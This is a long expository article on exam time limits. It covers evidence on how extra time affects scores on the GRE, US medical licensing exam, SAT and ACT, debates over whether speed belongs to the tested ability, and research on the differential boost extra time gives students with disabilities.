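The small GRE gains came from sections that most people could finish comfortably. The exam's former analytical section, which had 35 questions, had a much tighter time limit. Many of its questions were puzzles about arranging people or events under a list of conditions. The test developers chose a strict limit because they assumed that almost anyone could solve these puzzles given enough time. About 20 percent of candidates failed to finish, even when there was a penalty for it.

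At one point, candidates could receive a score after answering only 80 percent of the questions. Well-coached candidates realized that they could plan to stop after 28 of the 35 questions, which gave them 129 seconds per question instead of 103. ETS, which made the exam, then introduced a stiff penalty for incomplete tests, and people began guessing at the end instead. Guessing is dangerous on an adaptive test because each wrong answer brings an easier question, and missing an easy question lowers the estimate of ability even further. Four or five unlucky guesses could lower a candidate's score by hundreds of points.

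Researchers also compared candidates whom the computer had rated as equally able after 29 questions. Those with more time left for the remaining questions averaged 664 on the analytical section, and those with less time averaged 639. The time was not assigned at random, because candidates with strong verbal skills tended to get harder and longer puzzles, which left them less time. The group with less time scored lower on the analytical section even though it scored higher on the verbal one. ETS eventually replaced the analytical section with an essay test.

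The quantitative section could have had a similar problem, because chance determined how many slow questions each person got. A question on simultaneous equations took about 90 seconds on average, while an equally difficult one on negative exponents took 30. But Bridgeman and Cline found no evidence that people with slower sets of questions scored lower overall. If the time limit is loose enough, needing more time doesn't necessarily lower a person's score.

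### Where the gains stop

Most of these experiments compared only two or three time limits. *A Comparison of Experimental and Observational Approaches* (Harik, Clauser and colleagues, 2018) compared five, using 2012 data from the US medical licensing exam, so it shows more about how the benefit changes as time increases. The exam had eight one-hour sections of about 44 questions each. The researchers randomly gave candidates a last section with 28, 32, 36, 40 or 44 questions and compared results on the questions that the sections shared.

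Scores generally improved a little as the number of questions fell from 44 to 32, which raised the time per question from 82 seconds to 113. Cutting the section to 28 questions, or 129 seconds each, brought no further gain, and the average was slightly lower than with 32. When the researchers repeated the experiment in 2015 without the 40-question version, they found the same pattern. On this exam, the benefit ended at around 40 percent more time than the standard.

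The SAT and ACT results for single questions may show the same leveling off. The verbal question that rose from 0.64 to 0.70 was already at 0.70 with 27 questions in the section and rose no further with 23. The ACT reading question reached about 0.65 in both extended-time conditions.

People kept using the time after it had stopped helping them. The medical candidates spent longer on each question when they had 28 questions than when they had 32, probably rechecking their answers because the stakes were high. Steven Wise found something similar on a 50-question school test in 2015. Over the last 40 questions, students' average time per question fell from 52 seconds to 33, but their accuracy didn't noticeably change. A full exam room at the end of a test therefore doesn't show that everyone needed more time.

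A time limit can do harm even when few people guess or leave blanks. Harik and colleagues could check this because the computer shuffled the questions for each candidate, so those in the last position were no harder than the rest. In the 44-question section, candidates got 71 percent right over the first 32 positions. Some never reached the last question, and others guessed rapidly, with about a 20 percent chance of being right. Together, these effects should have lowered the share correct in the last position to 67 percent, but it fell to 64 percent.

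So nearly half of the drop came from people who were still trying to solve the question but working too fast. Even this understates the effect, because anyone who hurried from the start also lowered the 71 percent baseline. Candidates for exams like this one often practice their pacing for weeks, and good pacing removes most of the signs of time pressure that test makers look for. But it "cannot make an insufficient amount of time sufficient," as Harik, Feinberg and Clauser remark in the chapter on the repeat study.

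If the standard limit is already generous, extra time should make almost no difference. Brooks, Case and Young reported an example in 2004 from the Stanford 10, a school achievement test that normally has suggested times but no fixed limit. They strictly enforced the suggested times in about 150 randomly selected classrooms and compared the results with those of 360,000 students who had taken the test untimed. In every subject and grade, average scores differed by less than one question. Students in grades 1 to 6 did slightly better without a limit, while those in grades 7 to 10 did slightly better with one. Bridgeman speculates that a little time pressure makes older students take a test more seriously when it has no consequences for them.

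*Extra time in assessments* (Cuff, Keys and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 studies for Ofqual, many of them comparisons of students with and without disabilities. Most found that extra time helped at least some people. In the few where no group benefited, the standard limit had probably been ample. One study found that extra time in a statistics exam helped students with high test anxiety but not those with low test anxiety. In another, on arithmetic, people gained about equally whatever their level of math anxiety. A few studies found that extra time lowered some scores, possibly because people changed correct answers.

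Nearly all the evidence for a plateau comes from short questions with fixed answers. After two minutes on a multiple-choice question about a diagnosis, a doctor either knows the relevant facts or doesn't. Longer tasks give people more ways to use extra time, and in one study of a writing test, slow, average and fast writers all did better when given more. These experiments don't show where the gains would stop on a hard mathematical proof or a large programming problem, where someone might make progress for days.

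### More time per question on the SAT and ACT

Test makers have recently loosened the time limits on both main US college admissions exams. College Board finished moving the SAT from paper to computer in March 2024. The new exam takes about two hours instead of nearly three, but the test-preparation company Applerouth (2022) estimated that it gives students roughly 15 percent more time per question. Students now have an average of 1.19 minutes for each reading and writing question and 1.59 minutes for each math question, according to College Board's *Digital SAT Suite of Assessments Technical Manual* (2024).

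The digital SAT has fewer questions, which makes scores less reliable, but it makes up for much of that loss by adapting to the student. Everyone starts each subject with a set of questions of mixed difficulty, and the computer then chooses a harder or easier second set based on how the student did. Strong students spend less time on questions too easy to measure their ability, and weak students spend less on questions they have no chance of answering.

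Before the launch, College Board ran its own timing experiment in the fall of 2021. It gave comparable groups of volunteers identical sections under different time limits and asked them about the experience. According to College Board's *Digital SAT Research Summary* (2023), the great majority already had enough time to finish without feeling rushed, but a few more minutes would help some others in reading and writing. College Board lengthened that section from 60 minutes to 64 and cut it from 56 questions to 54, which gave students about 11 percent more time per question. In math, it removed two of the 46 questions and kept the 70-minute limit.

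The ACT, which had allowed much less time per question, followed in 2025. Its math section went from 60 questions in 60 minutes to 45 in 50, and its reading section from 40 questions in 35 minutes to 36 in 40. Both sections now allow about 67 seconds per question. The SAT still allows over 40 percent more time per math question than the ACT, though the two tests ask different questions.

These changes raise the question of whether an SAT score from 2025 means the same as one from 2020. In 2022 College Board had students take both the paper and the digital exam about a month apart, and concluded that scores on the two are directly comparable. It linked the scores by percentile, matching each score on one exam to the score that the same share of students reached on the other. A 600 therefore marks about the same place in the group on either exam. But this method can't show whether students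 answered more questions correctly because they had more time, since the conversion would remove any gain that everybody shared.

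## When speed is part of the ability being tested

The makers of the SAT and ACT could loosen their time limits without changing the purpose of the exams, because neither is meant to measure speed. Some other exams are meant to measure it, and extra time on those removes part of what the score should show. For many exams, people disagree about whether speed is part of the ability being tested, and the makers have never said whether it is.

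### Three kinds of test

Besides speed tests and power tests, Kane adds a third kind, time-sensitive performance tests, which measure how well people handle a task with its own deadline, such as landing a plane or treating a stroke.

An extra hour invalidates the score on a speed test. Someone given an extra hour on a five-minute typing test types for 65 minutes and produces about 13 times as many words. An examiner who recorded the time could still work out the words per minute, but couldn't meaningfully compare the word count with a five-minute norm.

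On a time-sensitive performance test, an extra hour distorts the score. A candidate treating a simulated stroke might reach the right diagnosis in that hour, but a real patient could be beyond help by then. The score would still reflect medical knowledge but overstate the ability to treat strokes. A limit much tighter than the real deadline would also distort the score. Kane adds that these performances have to be fast enough for their purpose, but that going faster is not necessarily better. An AI system would fail if it took three days to diagnose the stroke, but it would earn no extra credit for doing so in three seconds.

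Test makers can find out by experiment when a time limit starts to affect scores. In 2017 Clauser, Margolis and Clauser gave candidates for the US medical licensing exam 15, 20 or the standard 25 minutes to manage a simulated patient on a computer. As Holmes reports in *Time limits and speed of working in assessments*, 20 minutes made little difference on most cases, but 15 minutes lowered scores considerably. The exam's makers still need to learn from the job itself how long a doctor on a ward would have, because the experiment can't show that.

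On a power test, an extra hour may make the score more accurate. *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off* quotes the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's definition of a person's ability as the level of difficulty at which they have an even chance of success in infinite time. The extra hour brings the test closer to that condition for anyone who would otherwise run out of time.

The same questions can be used in different kinds of test, because validity depends on how people interpret the scores. Forty arithmetic problems might be a power test in a school and a speed test for an employer who needs quick calculation. Holmes notes that some selection tests look much like academic exams but have strict time limits on purpose.

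### The argument for measuring speed

Lovett argues that speed is part of the ability being tested more often than testers assume. An exam should measure the skills that matter to the people who use its scores, and many of them, particularly in the professions, need people who work quickly as well as accurately. Lovett also treats speed as a sign of how deeply a person has learned something. If these premises hold, a time limit helps an exam measure what it is meant to measure, and extra time can hide a real weakness.

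The evidence on what professions need comes mainly from surveys. In 2013 the National Board of Osteopathic Medical Examiners (NBOME), which runs the licensing exams for one of the two kinds of US physician, surveyed 290 faculty members at osteopathic medical schools. It defined "knowledge fluency" as the ability to recall and apply information "accurately and without hesitation", and over 93 percent agreed that this was a professional standard critical to protecting the public. Over 85 percent opposed removing the time limits from the licensing exams, and almost half favored reporting how long each candidate took.

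The survey is unpublished, and it is weaker evidence than the 93 percent makes it seem. The definition combines accuracy with speed, and nearly all medical teachers would agree that doctors should recall information accurately. The answers on time limits are more direct evidence, but they are opinions about an exam rather than observations of how fast doctors need to work.

In 1994 Jason Millman asked more than 200 New York attorneys how important it was to read, think and write "under tight time constraints" when using each of nine legal skills. The vast majority said it was at least somewhat important for reading and thinking, and at least 60 percent said the same about writing. The share who called it very important ranged from 20 to 71 percent.

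A later job analysis for the organization that writes most US bar exams surveyed more than 1,600 lawyers in their first three years of practice. The lawyers rated "working within established time constraints" at 3.44 on a scale from 0 to 4, above diligence (3.26) and advocacy (3.24). But that phrase also covers filing a document by Friday's deadline, which differs greatly from answering exam questions minutes apart. A skill can also be essential to a job without being something every exam for that job is meant to measure. Interpersonal skills received the same rating as working within time constraints, and a written bar exam doesn't measure them.

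Lovett's other main premise, that speed is a sign of depth, draws on research into how people learn. Behavioral psychologists have found that learners first become accurate and then fluent, meaning both accurate and quick. Fluent learners retain a skill longer, apply it better to new problems and can use it longer without tiring. Experts are also usually faster than beginners. In a 1989 study of five groups, from junior medical students to dermatologists, groups with more expertise identified more skin conditions correctly and took less time to reach a correct answer.

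However, the experts had many more years of training than the students. Candidates for a licensing exam have had roughly the same training, so differences in their pace may have other causes, such as caution or slow reading, and the fastest candidate isn't necessarily the most expert.

Woods, Howey and colleagues (2006), in *Speed kills?*, tested the link between speed and depth more directly. They taught psychology undergraduates about four invented hormonal diseases. One group learned only the signs and symptoms, while the other also learned what caused them. The students then diagnosed new cases, either as quickly as possible or taking their time. Their accuracy was as follows:

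| What students learned | As quickly as possible | Taking their time |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms and causes | 71% | 67% |
| Symptoms only | 66% | 73% |

In this study, the students who understood the causes made more accurate diagnoses than the others when everyone hurried, but less accurate ones when everyone took their time. Lovett cites the study as evidence that deeper knowledge shows only under time pressure, but does not mention this reversal. The most accurate diagnoses came from students with shallower knowledge who worked slowly. An examiner should therefore hurry students to find those with deeper understanding, but not to find out how accurate they can be.

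Time pressure can even help experts. In a 2004 study, Beilock and colleagues found that experienced golfers putted better under time pressure, while novices did worse. But putting is largely automatic for a practiced golfer, and few exam questions can be answered automatically.

The importance of speed may also depend on the subject. Powers and Swinton analyzed the answers of 8,000 GRE candidates and concluded that speed was relevant to quantitative ability but irrelevant to understanding continuous text. An exam that tests both would then need a different policy on time for each section.

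### The argument for leaving speed out

The publishers of the main US admissions exams hardly mention speed when they describe what they measure. Bridgeman quotes College Board's claim for the SAT reading test, which is about understanding a broad range of challenging texts and doesn't mention speed. The claim for the math test includes "fluency", but the descriptions that follow never connect it with speed. ACT's technical manual says that the time limits used for trying out questions let most students answer all of them, and the GRE's specifications rule out speeded sections. More recently, ACT has said that features such as extra time per question let students "showcase their skills more accurately", which implies that the old limit made it harder for them to do so.

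According to Holmes, neither the government's subject requirements nor the exam boards' specifications for England's main school exams mention speed. A college might want students who read quickly, but it can't assume a score measures reading speed when the publisher has never claimed it does.

In *Four Empirically Based Reasons Not to Administer Time-Limited Tests* (2020), Morton Ann Gernsbacher, Raechel Soicher and Kathryn Becker-Blease reviewed studies from the past century, across many subjects and levels of education, and found little or no link between how fast people worked and how well they did. They argued that time limits make tests less valid, reliable, inclusive and equitable. According to McMaster University's *Spotlight on SOTL*, they made an exception for tests that specifically assess speed.

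Weiner, Park and colleagues, including Gernsbacher, make the same case for medical exams in *The myth that slow test-takers are worse students* (2026). They suggest that any teacher with a large class can check the claim by comparing grades with the order in which students hand in their papers. Slow students do as well as fast ones on average if everyone has time to finish. If the teacher stops the exam early, the slow students look less capable because they have answered fewer questions.

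Weiner and colleagues also cite evidence that hurrying harms medical work. In one experiment, senior residents all diagnosed written cases in the same amount of time, but the half who saw cues suggesting they were behind schedule made 37 percent more errors. In another study, time pressure made 43 trained novices and 20 experts less precise at keyhole surgery. The experts lost less precision than the novices but, unlike the golfers, did not improve.

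Weiner and colleagues found one study that supports the opposite view. In it, 75 residents imagined being alone in an emergency department with 25 patients to see in 30 minutes, or 72 seconds each. The faster residents were more accurate. Weiner and colleagues reply that such conditions are rare and that the study didn't test how the slower residents would have done without the time pressure.

Speed may still matter in medicine, despite the finding about errors. British family doctors usually have ten minutes for an appointment, including the diagnosis and any prescription. If time pressure causes errors, patients have good reason to want a doctor who can work accurately under it, and an exam could try to measure that ability. Weiner and colleagues accept strict time limits for simulations of emergencies such as cardiac arrest, and perhaps for taking a patient's history. They object to limits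 on written exams because they consider answering multiple-choice questions quickly a separate skill from working quickly with patients.

They support this with research showing that speed at one task rarely carries over to another. In a classic experiment, people who had practiced pressing one set of keys quickly were no faster than anyone else with a new set. But key presses are a poor model for clinical reasoning. Lovett takes the opposite view, arguing that questions about patient cases probably involve much the same thinking as medical practice. This is plausible, but it isn't evidence that candidates who answer faster will also work faster as doctors.

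Weiner and colleagues write that written medical exams are not meant to assess speed in the workplace. Osteopathic licensing exams are at least a partial exception, since NBOME lists knowledge fluency among the things they are designed to assess.

### Does a weak link make speed irrelevant?

Lovett calls the weak link between speed and accuracy a "red herring". Suppose two candidates each answer 80 percent of the questions correctly with no time limit, but one needs two hours and the other four. A weak link means that such pairs are common, but a hospital may still have good reason to prefer the faster candidate. Lovett gives a similar reply to the finding that people make more mistakes when they hurry. Some people still need less time than others to reach the same accuracy, and this difference may be valuable.

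Lovett's reply is logically correct, but it weakens another part of the argument. If the fast candidates in a group know no more than the slow ones, speed isn't a sign of deeper knowledge in that group, and the research on experts gives little support for a time limit. The remaining argument for a limit is that users of the score need speed for its own sake, which someone has to show separately for each exam.

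Lovett could answer that finishing time is a poor measure of how fast a person can work. People rarely work at full pace unless the time limit is tight, as Holmes points out, and many spend spare time checking their answers. Researchers at Columbia University's Teachers College found that students spent longer on questions when they reported trying harder and when the questions contained more words. If able students work quickly but also check more carefully, their finishing times could hide a real link between speed and ability. But the same reasoning makes exam pace a doubtful guide to how fast someone would work on the job.

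A time limit is a crude way to measure speed. On a 40-question exam, one candidate might reach only 30 questions and get 24 right, while another finishes early and also gets 24 right. They get the same score, though the first is slow and accurate and the second is fast and often wrong. An employer who cares about speed would learn more if each candidate's time were reported separately. Almost half of the osteopathic faculty wanted this kind of reporting.

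A time limit may also change how people solve the problems. An article on Encyclopedia.pub cites a 2020 meta-analysis of Raven's matrices, a reasoning test in which people complete visual patterns. In that analysis, adding a time limit substantially changed how scores correlated with other abilities. This suggests that people used partly different mental processes when hurried, so the timed and untimed versions may not measure quite the same thing.

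The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Lovett says that if careful thought shows speed isn't part of the ability being tested, the time limit should be very generous, and people who want still more time should get it without an extensive review of their disability. Weiner and colleagues would give everyone the longest extension now in common use, usually double time. They disagree mainly about written professional exams, where Lovett suspects that speed will often turn out to matter and Weiner and colleagues see no good evidence that it does.

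### Target skills and access skills

To decide whether a particular person should get extra time, Lovett distinguishes target skills, which the test is meant to measure, from access skills, which people need only to take the test. On a written anthropology exam, knowledge of anthropology is a target skill and adequate eyesight is an access skill. An accommodation should make up for a weak access skill but not for a weak target skill.

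This distinction helps to answer the first of Phillips's questions about accommodations. The full list has five:

1. Does it change the skill that the test measures?
2. Do scores with it have a different meaning from scores without it?
3. Would people without disabilities benefit from it too?
4. Could the person adapt to the standard conditions?
5. Does the evidence of disability, or the policy itself, rest on procedures of doubtful validity or reliability?

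An extension can meet one of these criteria but not another. For example, giving a slow reader extra time may not change the skill a mathematics exam measures, but the same extra time may also help many people who have no disability. Researchers have studied the second question partly by checking whether scores with extra time predict later results as well as scores under standard time do.

Whether speed is part of the ability being tested also matters in US law. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires test makers to offer reasonable accommodations, but a "fundamental alteration" of the test does not count as reasonable. In England, Holmes warns that extra time might no longer be a valid adjustment if school exams began to assess speed deliberately. Exam boards would also have to tell candidates clearly that speed counted.

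Lovett illustrates the distinction with Susan, an invented 21-year-old who has a reading disability and wants extra time on a graduate admissions test. Susan has repeatedly scored below average on diagnostic tests of reading speed. On college admissions tests, she scored at the 10th percentile in reading with standard time and at the 40th on a different exam with extra time. This evidence would generally support extra time, provided that reading speed is only an access skill. The percentiles alone would be weak evidence, since the exams differed and many people without disabilities also do better with more time.

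### One slow reader, three exams

Suppose Susan understands what she reads but reads at half the speed of most people. On a history exam, reading speed is normally an access skill. If the exam lasts two hours and most candidates spend 40 minutes reading and 80 minutes thinking and writing, Susan needs 80 minutes for each, or 160 in total. A 25 percent extension gives her 150 minutes, 10 too few, while a 50 percent extension gives her 180, 20 more than she needs.

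Whether Susan's spare 20 minutes are unfair depends on the other candidates. She has an advantage if they were rushing too, but she gains little that they would have wanted if they already had enough time. Even on an essay exam, the advantage may be limited. In a 2017 study of 45-minute English literature exams, Tom Benton found that average marks rose with essay length up to about 700 words and then leveled off. Handwriting speed is a separate problem, because it can hold back a student who reads quickly and knows the subject well. Holmes regards it as irrelevant on any exam that doesn't set out to measure it.

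A reading-fluency test is meant to measure the slowness in Susan's reading. Suppose the test counts how many words a person reads correctly in one minute, and Susan reads 75 while most people read 150. With two minutes she would also reach 150, and the score would wrongly suggest that she reads at the usual speed. Extra time would be wrong for her here, but if a written version required people to mark their answers by hand, a fast reader with a condition that slows hand movement could fairly have longer.

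The bar exam is harder to judge. Its main target skills are legal knowledge and reasoning, which suggests treating Susan the same way as on the history exam. But most of the attorneys in Millman's survey thought that competent lawyers should be able to read under tight time constraints, which makes reading speed look like a target skill too. Their answers don't show how fast a lawyer needs to read. Susan might struggle to read a new document in the middle of a hearing but have no difficulty preparing a will over several days.

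One solution is to time only the tasks for which speed matters. NBOME did this in a clinical skills exam in which candidates examined actors playing patients. It limited each encounter to 14 minutes, according to *Relationship Between Encounter Time and Candidate Performance on COMLEX-USA Level 2-PE*, and gave nobody extra time with the patient. Candidates with disabilities could still ask for longer breaks or more time to type their notes. The exam ended when NBOME suspended it in February 2021 because of the pandemic, according to its *Special Commission Final Report* (2022).

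A bar exam could likewise include a short, strictly timed reading task, with a limit based on real legal work, and allow extra time on everything else. If the whole exam has one time limit, Susan might fail under the standard limit even though she knows the law and reads fast enough for much of a lawyer's work. With extra time, she might pass without showing whether she could keep up in court.

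## Differential boost: who gains more from extra time

If a testing agency gives Susan extra time on an exam that isn't meant to measure reading speed, other candidates may object that they would have scored higher with extra time too. Phillips's third question about accommodations is whether these candidates are right, and researchers have worked on it for decades. *A Summary of Research on the Effects of Test Accommodations* (Thompson, Blount and Thurlow, 2002) found that more than half of 46 recent studies compared how much students with and without disabilities gained from accommodations.

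### The interaction hypothesis and D

The strict form of the interaction hypothesis predicts that extra time raises the scores of only the people who need it. In statistics, an interaction is an effect that depends on a second variable, in this case disability. The hypothesis assumes that people without a disability already do as well as they can under the standard limit. If that is true, the other candidates lose nothing when Susan gets extra time.

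Experiments with the general population make the strict form doubtful, since ordinary test takers often gain at least a little. Many researchers therefore look for a differential boost, which means that people with the disability gain more, whether or not the others gain too. Its size is:

D = (average gain with the disability) − (average gain without it)

Suppose extra time raises the average score from 480 to 520 for students with a learning disability, and from 550 to 560 for other students. The gains are 40 and 10, so D is 30. This is a differential boost, although the strict hypothesis fails because the other students gained 10 points. If the gains were 20 and 35, D would be −15, and extra time would widen the gap between the groups while still helping both.

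To estimate D, researchers need scores from both groups under both time limits. Each of the four averages contains random error, so D is much less certain than any one of them. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 100 and each average comes from 40 different people. The standard error of D is then 100 × √(4/40), or about 32 points, so a true D of 30 points would be hard to distinguish from zero. Reducing the standard error to 10 points would take 400 people in each of the four conditions. Testing the same people under both limits helps reduce the error, but many of the experiments have been small.

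### How the test and the scale can change the answer

In 1991 Runyan gave a reading test to 16 college students with learning disabilities and 15 without. Runyan recorded their scores after the standard 20 minutes and again when they had finished, without telling them in advance that they could continue. Only the students with learning disabilities gained significantly, and with extra time they scored about as well as the others had in 20 minutes. The result seems to support the strict hypothesis. However, *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance*, by Sireci, Li and Scarpati, cites a later reviewer, Zuriff, who pointed out that anyone who finished within 20 minutes could not gain from extra time.

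This is a ceiling effect, and it can change the sign of D. Imagine two pupils who answer every arithmetic problem correctly. One has attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and solves three problems a minute, and the other solves four. Both work for 10 minutes and then get another five:

| Problems on the test | Gain of the pupil with ADHD | Gain of the other pupil | D |
|---|---|---|---|
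| 40 | 10 (30 to 40) | 0 (40 to 40) | 10 |
| 200 | 15 (30 to 45) | 20 (40 to 60) | −5 |

For the same two pupils working at the same speeds, the length of the test determines who gains more from extra time. On the short test, the faster pupil has already finished, so only the slower one can gain. On the long test, both keep working, and the faster pupil gets more done in the extra minutes.

Lewandowski and colleagues found the second pattern in 2007. On a highly speeded mathematics test, middle school students without ADHD gained more from extra time than students with ADHD did. Lovett explains in Margolis and Feinberg that nearly everyone without a disability works through the whole extension on such a test. On a moderately speeded test, some of them finish early and gain nothing from the extra time, so a positive D is more likely.

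Lack of knowledge can have the opposite effect to a ceiling. Low scorers on the SAT gained nothing from extra time because they couldn't solve the remaining questions. If students with a disability also score lower for other reasons, they may gain less from extra time, which may hide a differential boost.

The scale causes a separate problem. Suppose one group improves from 50 to 60 percent correct and another from 90 to 95 percent. The first group gains more in percentage points, 10 against 5. But the first group has cut its errors by a fifth, from 50 percent to 40, while the second has halved them, from 10 percent to 5. Log-odds, which many statistical models of test scores use, give more weight to this kind of change:

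- First group: ln(0.60/0.40) − ln(0.50/0.50) = 0.41
- Second group: ln(0.95/0.05) − ln(0.90/0.10) = 0.75

If the first group has the disability, D is 5 in percentage points but −0.34 in log-odds. Both scales are valid. Percentage points measure how many more questions people answered correctly, while log-odds account for how little room the stronger group had to improve. A differential boost that appears on only one of the two scales is therefore weak evidence that the disability made the difference. Comparisons between AI models that start from different scores have the same problem.

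Whether a study finds a differential boost can depend on how it measures gains. In a 2001 experiment, Schulte, Elliott and Kratochwill paired 43 fourth-graders with disabilities with 43 without, and gave both members of each pair the same accommodations on a mathematics test, most often extra time and having the test read aloud. Students with disabilities gained more in total score, but there was almost no differential boost in the proficiency levels that states use to report results. On that measure, 40 percent of the students with disabilities and 37 percent of the others moved up, and about 14 percent of each group moved down.

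D also depends on the comparison group. In 2000 Huesman and Frisbie reported that sixth-graders with learning disabilities gained 0.61 of a grade level on a reading test with extra time. Students without disabilities gained 0.38 in one school district and 0.09 in another, so D was either 0.23 or 0.52. The district with the smaller gain started about two grades ahead, which suggests that part of the larger D came from the difference in reading level rather than from disability. The researchers had planned to assign students at random, but administrative problems prevented it.

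### Gains with and without disabilities

Sireci and colleagues reviewed 38 empirical studies of accommodations for students with disabilities and students learning English. They concluded that the strict interaction hypothesis was "on shaky ground", particularly for extra time, because students without disabilities typically gained as well. They proposed differential boost as a revised hypothesis because students with disabilities usually gained more.

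Lovett reports in Margolis and Feinberg that three later reviews, by Sireci, Scarpati and Li (2005), Lovett (2010), and Cahan, Nirel and Alkoby (2016), all found that students both with and without disabilities gain from extra time. Students seem to expect this. In one large survey, about 87 percent of college students in each group thought that 50 percent more time would raise their scores on an important test at least somewhat.

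Zuriff's 2000 review shows how much the results depend on the test. It covered five experiments with 31 to 126 participants each. Students with learning disabilities did better with extra time in 31 of 32 comparisons, and students without disabilities did better in half. The strict hypothesis held in all six comparisons that used the ACT and in none of the four that used the GRE. Most of the other comparisons used the reading test that Runyan used, which appears to be speeded, so it would be unsurprising if everyone gained.

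Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies statistically, give a clearer idea of the size of the effect. In 1999 Chiu and Pearson combined 20 studies. Vanchu-Orosco (2012), in *A Meta-Analysis of Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*, combined 34 studies that provided 119 separate estimates. The average gains, in standard deviations, were:

| Meta-analysis | With disabilities | Without disabilities | D |
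|---|---|---|---|
| Chiu and Pearson, all accommodations | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Chiu and Pearson, extra time only | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Vanchu-Orosco, all accommodations | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Chiu and Pearson found that extra time helped students with disabilities more than the average accommodation did, but it helped other students almost as much. On a scale with a standard deviation of 100, the gains would be 37 points for students with disabilities and 30 for other students. Chiu and Pearson warned that results varied widely between studies, partly because "standard conditions" differed.

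Vanchu-Orosco concludes that students with disabilities benefit while others "gain little", though the others gained more than half as much. Students with disabilities gained 0.47 from changes in timing and scheduling alone, but determining the differential boost requires comparing that figure with the gain of other students. Among students with disabilities, the characteristics of the test on their own explained 35 percent of the variation in gains, the characteristics of the students 22 percent, and the kind of accommodation only 7 percent. A single average D for extra time is therefore a poor guide to what will happen on a particular exam.

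Data from real SAT sittings cover many more students but lack random assignment. In 1998 Camara, Copeland and Rothschild studied students who took the exam twice, about 9,000 with learning disabilities and 700,000 without disabilities. Those with learning disabilities who had standard time first and extra time second gained 38.1 points in math and 44.6 in verbal. Students without disabilities who had standard time twice gained 11.8 and 12.9, presumably from practice and another year of school. The difference, about 26 points in math and 32 in verbal, might be due to the extra time.

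Those estimates may be too high. A student who did unusually badly the first time has more reason to ask for extra time, and would probably have improved anyway. A much smaller group had extra time first and standard time second. Their scores fell by 6.1 points in math and 8.6 in verbal, although they might have been expected to rise by about 12. This implies that extra time added about 18 points in math and 22 in verbal. In Bridgeman's experiments with the general population, students gained about 20 points in math and no more than about 10 in verbal. The figures suggest a differential boost in verbal and little or none in math, though the students in Bridgeman's experiments may have had a different amount of extra time.

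The newest summary, *Extended Time* (2026) from the National Center on Educational Outcomes (NCEO) at the University of Minnesota, covers 26 studies of school students with disabilities and calls the research "inconclusive". Eleven studies found positive effects, three found mixed effects and twelve found no significant effect.

This count mixes two questions, whether extra time helps students with disabilities and whether it helps them more than others. For example, NCEO lists the 2007 study by Lewandowski and colleagues among those with no significant effect because students with ADHD did not gain more than their classmates, but extra time could still have raised their scores. NCEO also lists a 2004 study by Elliott and Marquart twice, once among the studies that found gains and once among those that didn't. The twelve studies without a significant effect therefore don't all show that extra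 time is useless.

Fewer researchers now run the experiments that could show who gains more from extra time. NCEO's *A Summary of the Research on the Effects of K–12 Test Accommodations* covers 13 studies published in 2024. Nine dealt with extra time, but only six of the 13 compared scores, and eight had fewer than 50 participants. Most were about how schools provide accommodations and what students and teachers think of them.

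### From group averages to individual students

Even a reliable D for a whole group wouldn't show which students need extra time. In a 2001 experiment with 100 students, Elliott, Kratochwill and McKevitt found that packages of accommodations, some of which included extra time, had a medium to large effect on more than 75 percent of students with disabilities and a similar effect on more than 55 percent of the other students. Anyone who used disability status to predict who would benefit would often have been wrong.

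In 2000 Lynn Fuchs and colleagues tried to measure the boost for each student. They gave short mathematics tests with and without accommodations to 192 students with learning disabilities and 181 without. For each accommodation, they calculated the average gain of the students without disabilities and added one standard deviation. A student with a learning disability qualified for the accommodation only by gaining more than this threshold. If students without disabilities gained two points on average, with a standard deviation of three, the threshold would be about five points, before a correction for chance fluctuations.

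As a group, the students with learning disabilities didn't gain more from extra time than the other students. They did gain more from accommodations on problem solving, which usually involves more reading. Teachers recommended accommodations for more students than the data supported, and their choices matched the measured gains poorly. Measuring each student's gain is fairer than guessing, but a single short test measures it imprecisely, and a student who knows the test's purpose could work slowly in the standard-time part.

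### Students who don't use their extra time

Students who are allowed extra time often don't need or want it. Researchers can now measure this on computer-based tests such as the 2017 mathematics test of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tracks what US students know. Eighth-graders took the test on tablets that recorded what they did and when. They normally had 30 minutes for a set of 15 questions, and students with extended time could take up to 90.

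Witmer, Lovett and Buzick found that nearly 60 percent of students with disabilities who took NAEP were eligible for extra time, but only 28.7 percent of those eligible used any (MSUToday, *Do students use extended-time testing accommodations?*, 2023). NAEP has no consequences for individual students, which probably explains part of the low use. Teachers College's *Research Question 1* reports that students who thought the test was unimportant were less likely to use the extra time. Students who had the computer read the questions aloud were more likely to use it.

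Group averages are harder to interpret when some students don't use their extra time. If 28 percent of students use the extension and gain 30 points each, while the rest gain nothing, the average gain is about 8 points. An experiment could then find a small D even though extra time greatly helped the students who used it.

Wei and Zhang (2023), in *Extended Time Accommodation and the Academic, Behavioral, and Psychological Outcomes of Students*, analyzed data from 1,530 students with learning disabilities who took the same NAEP test. Schools had granted 930 of them extra time, which 250 used and 680 did not. The other 600 had only the standard time. Students who used extra time scored significantly higher than these 600, while those who were granted it but didn't use it scored significantly lower than the 600. Students who used extra time also revisited questions more often and did better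 on time-consuming ones, such as a question that required several typed answers.

The users' higher scores don't show how much the extra time helped. Schools chose who could have it, and students chose whether to stay. Those who stayed may have been more motivated or better at mathematics from the start. The non-users' low scores also suggest that the groups differed from the start, since having the option of extra time is unlikely to make a student worse at mathematics. The study also has no group without disabilities, so it can't show a differential boost.

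Students who took about 45 minutes, 50 percent more than the standard time, did best. In IES's interview *What We are Learning from NAEP Data About Use of Extended Time* (2024), Wei argues that extra time lets students address every part of a complex question. Wei may be right, but the peak at 45 minutes doesn't show that everyone should stop then. Students who took 70 minutes may have done worse because they found the questions harder, and they might have done worse still if they had stopped at 45. The US medical licensing experiment assigned time limits at random, so its plateau at about 40 percent extra time is better evidence of where the benefit ends.

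A more direct approach is to count the points students earn after the standard limit. Teachers College reports that most fourth- and eighth-graders who used extra time earned no additional points during it. This suggests that much of their lead existed before the extra time began. However, the count may miss part of the benefit. Students who know they have 90 minutes can work more calmly from the start and make fewer mistakes in the first 30. In Wei and Zhang's data, even students who never used their extension reported less time pressure than students who weren't given one.

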